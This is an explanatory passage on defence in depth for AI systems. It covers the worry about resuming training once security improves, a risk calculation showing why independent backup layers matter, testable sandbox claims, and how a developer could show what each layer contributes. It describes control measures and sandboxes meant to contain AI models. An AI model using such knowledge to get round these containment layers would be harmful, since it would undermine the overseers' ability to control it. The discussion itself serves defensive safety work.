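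Better security might make matters worse by ending a pause in training too soon. In August 2026, *deepy's shortform* expressed the worry that OpenAI planned to resume training once its security was good enough, whether or not it had made progress on alignment. The new layers would then let OpenAI build a more dangerous model. This is a fair criticism of OpenAI's condition for restarting, but the remedy is a better condition, because worse security would have left the same model in a weaker sandbox.

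Engineers who work with layers would reject the choice between many weak layers and one strong one. Another commenter on OscarD's essay, zeshen, says that safety engineers add a second barrier because even an excellent one can fail, never to excuse a poor one. OscarD replies that budgets are limited, so somebody still has to choose. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, then at OpenAI, argues in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) that no single brilliant idea will make AI safe, and that safety will require defence in depth and a great deal of work on safety infrastructure before and after deployment.

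A backup is worth having even with a very strong safeguard, because the argument that the safeguard works may be wrong. Suppose a developer argues that its model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe. If there is a 1% chance that the argument contains a mistake, and the risk would then be 10%, the overall risk is about 0.1%, or 1,000 times the claimed figure. An independent layer that stopped nine in ten catastrophes would reduce this to 0.01%, while lowering the one-in-a-million estimate further would barely change it.

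Each layer should still come with a testable claim about what it contributes. *The Sandboxing Manifesto* argues that companies apply the word "sandbox" to so many products that it guarantees nothing, and proposes treating a sandbox as a claim that someone could prove wrong. "Agents run in a secure sandbox" is too vague to test, but an engineer could quickly disprove "No program in this sandbox can open a connection to any address except these 20" if it were false. A layer that cannot stop an attack itself can still pass such a test if it has another function, such as warning people who can stop the attack and will act on the warning.

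Weak layers can be useful against today's less skilled attackers, so this argument matters more as AI systems improve. A developer could answer it by publishing the results of switching off each layer in turn, and its spending on the strongest layer compared with all the others. If spending on the strongest layer falls as the developer adds safeguards, the critics are right about that developer.
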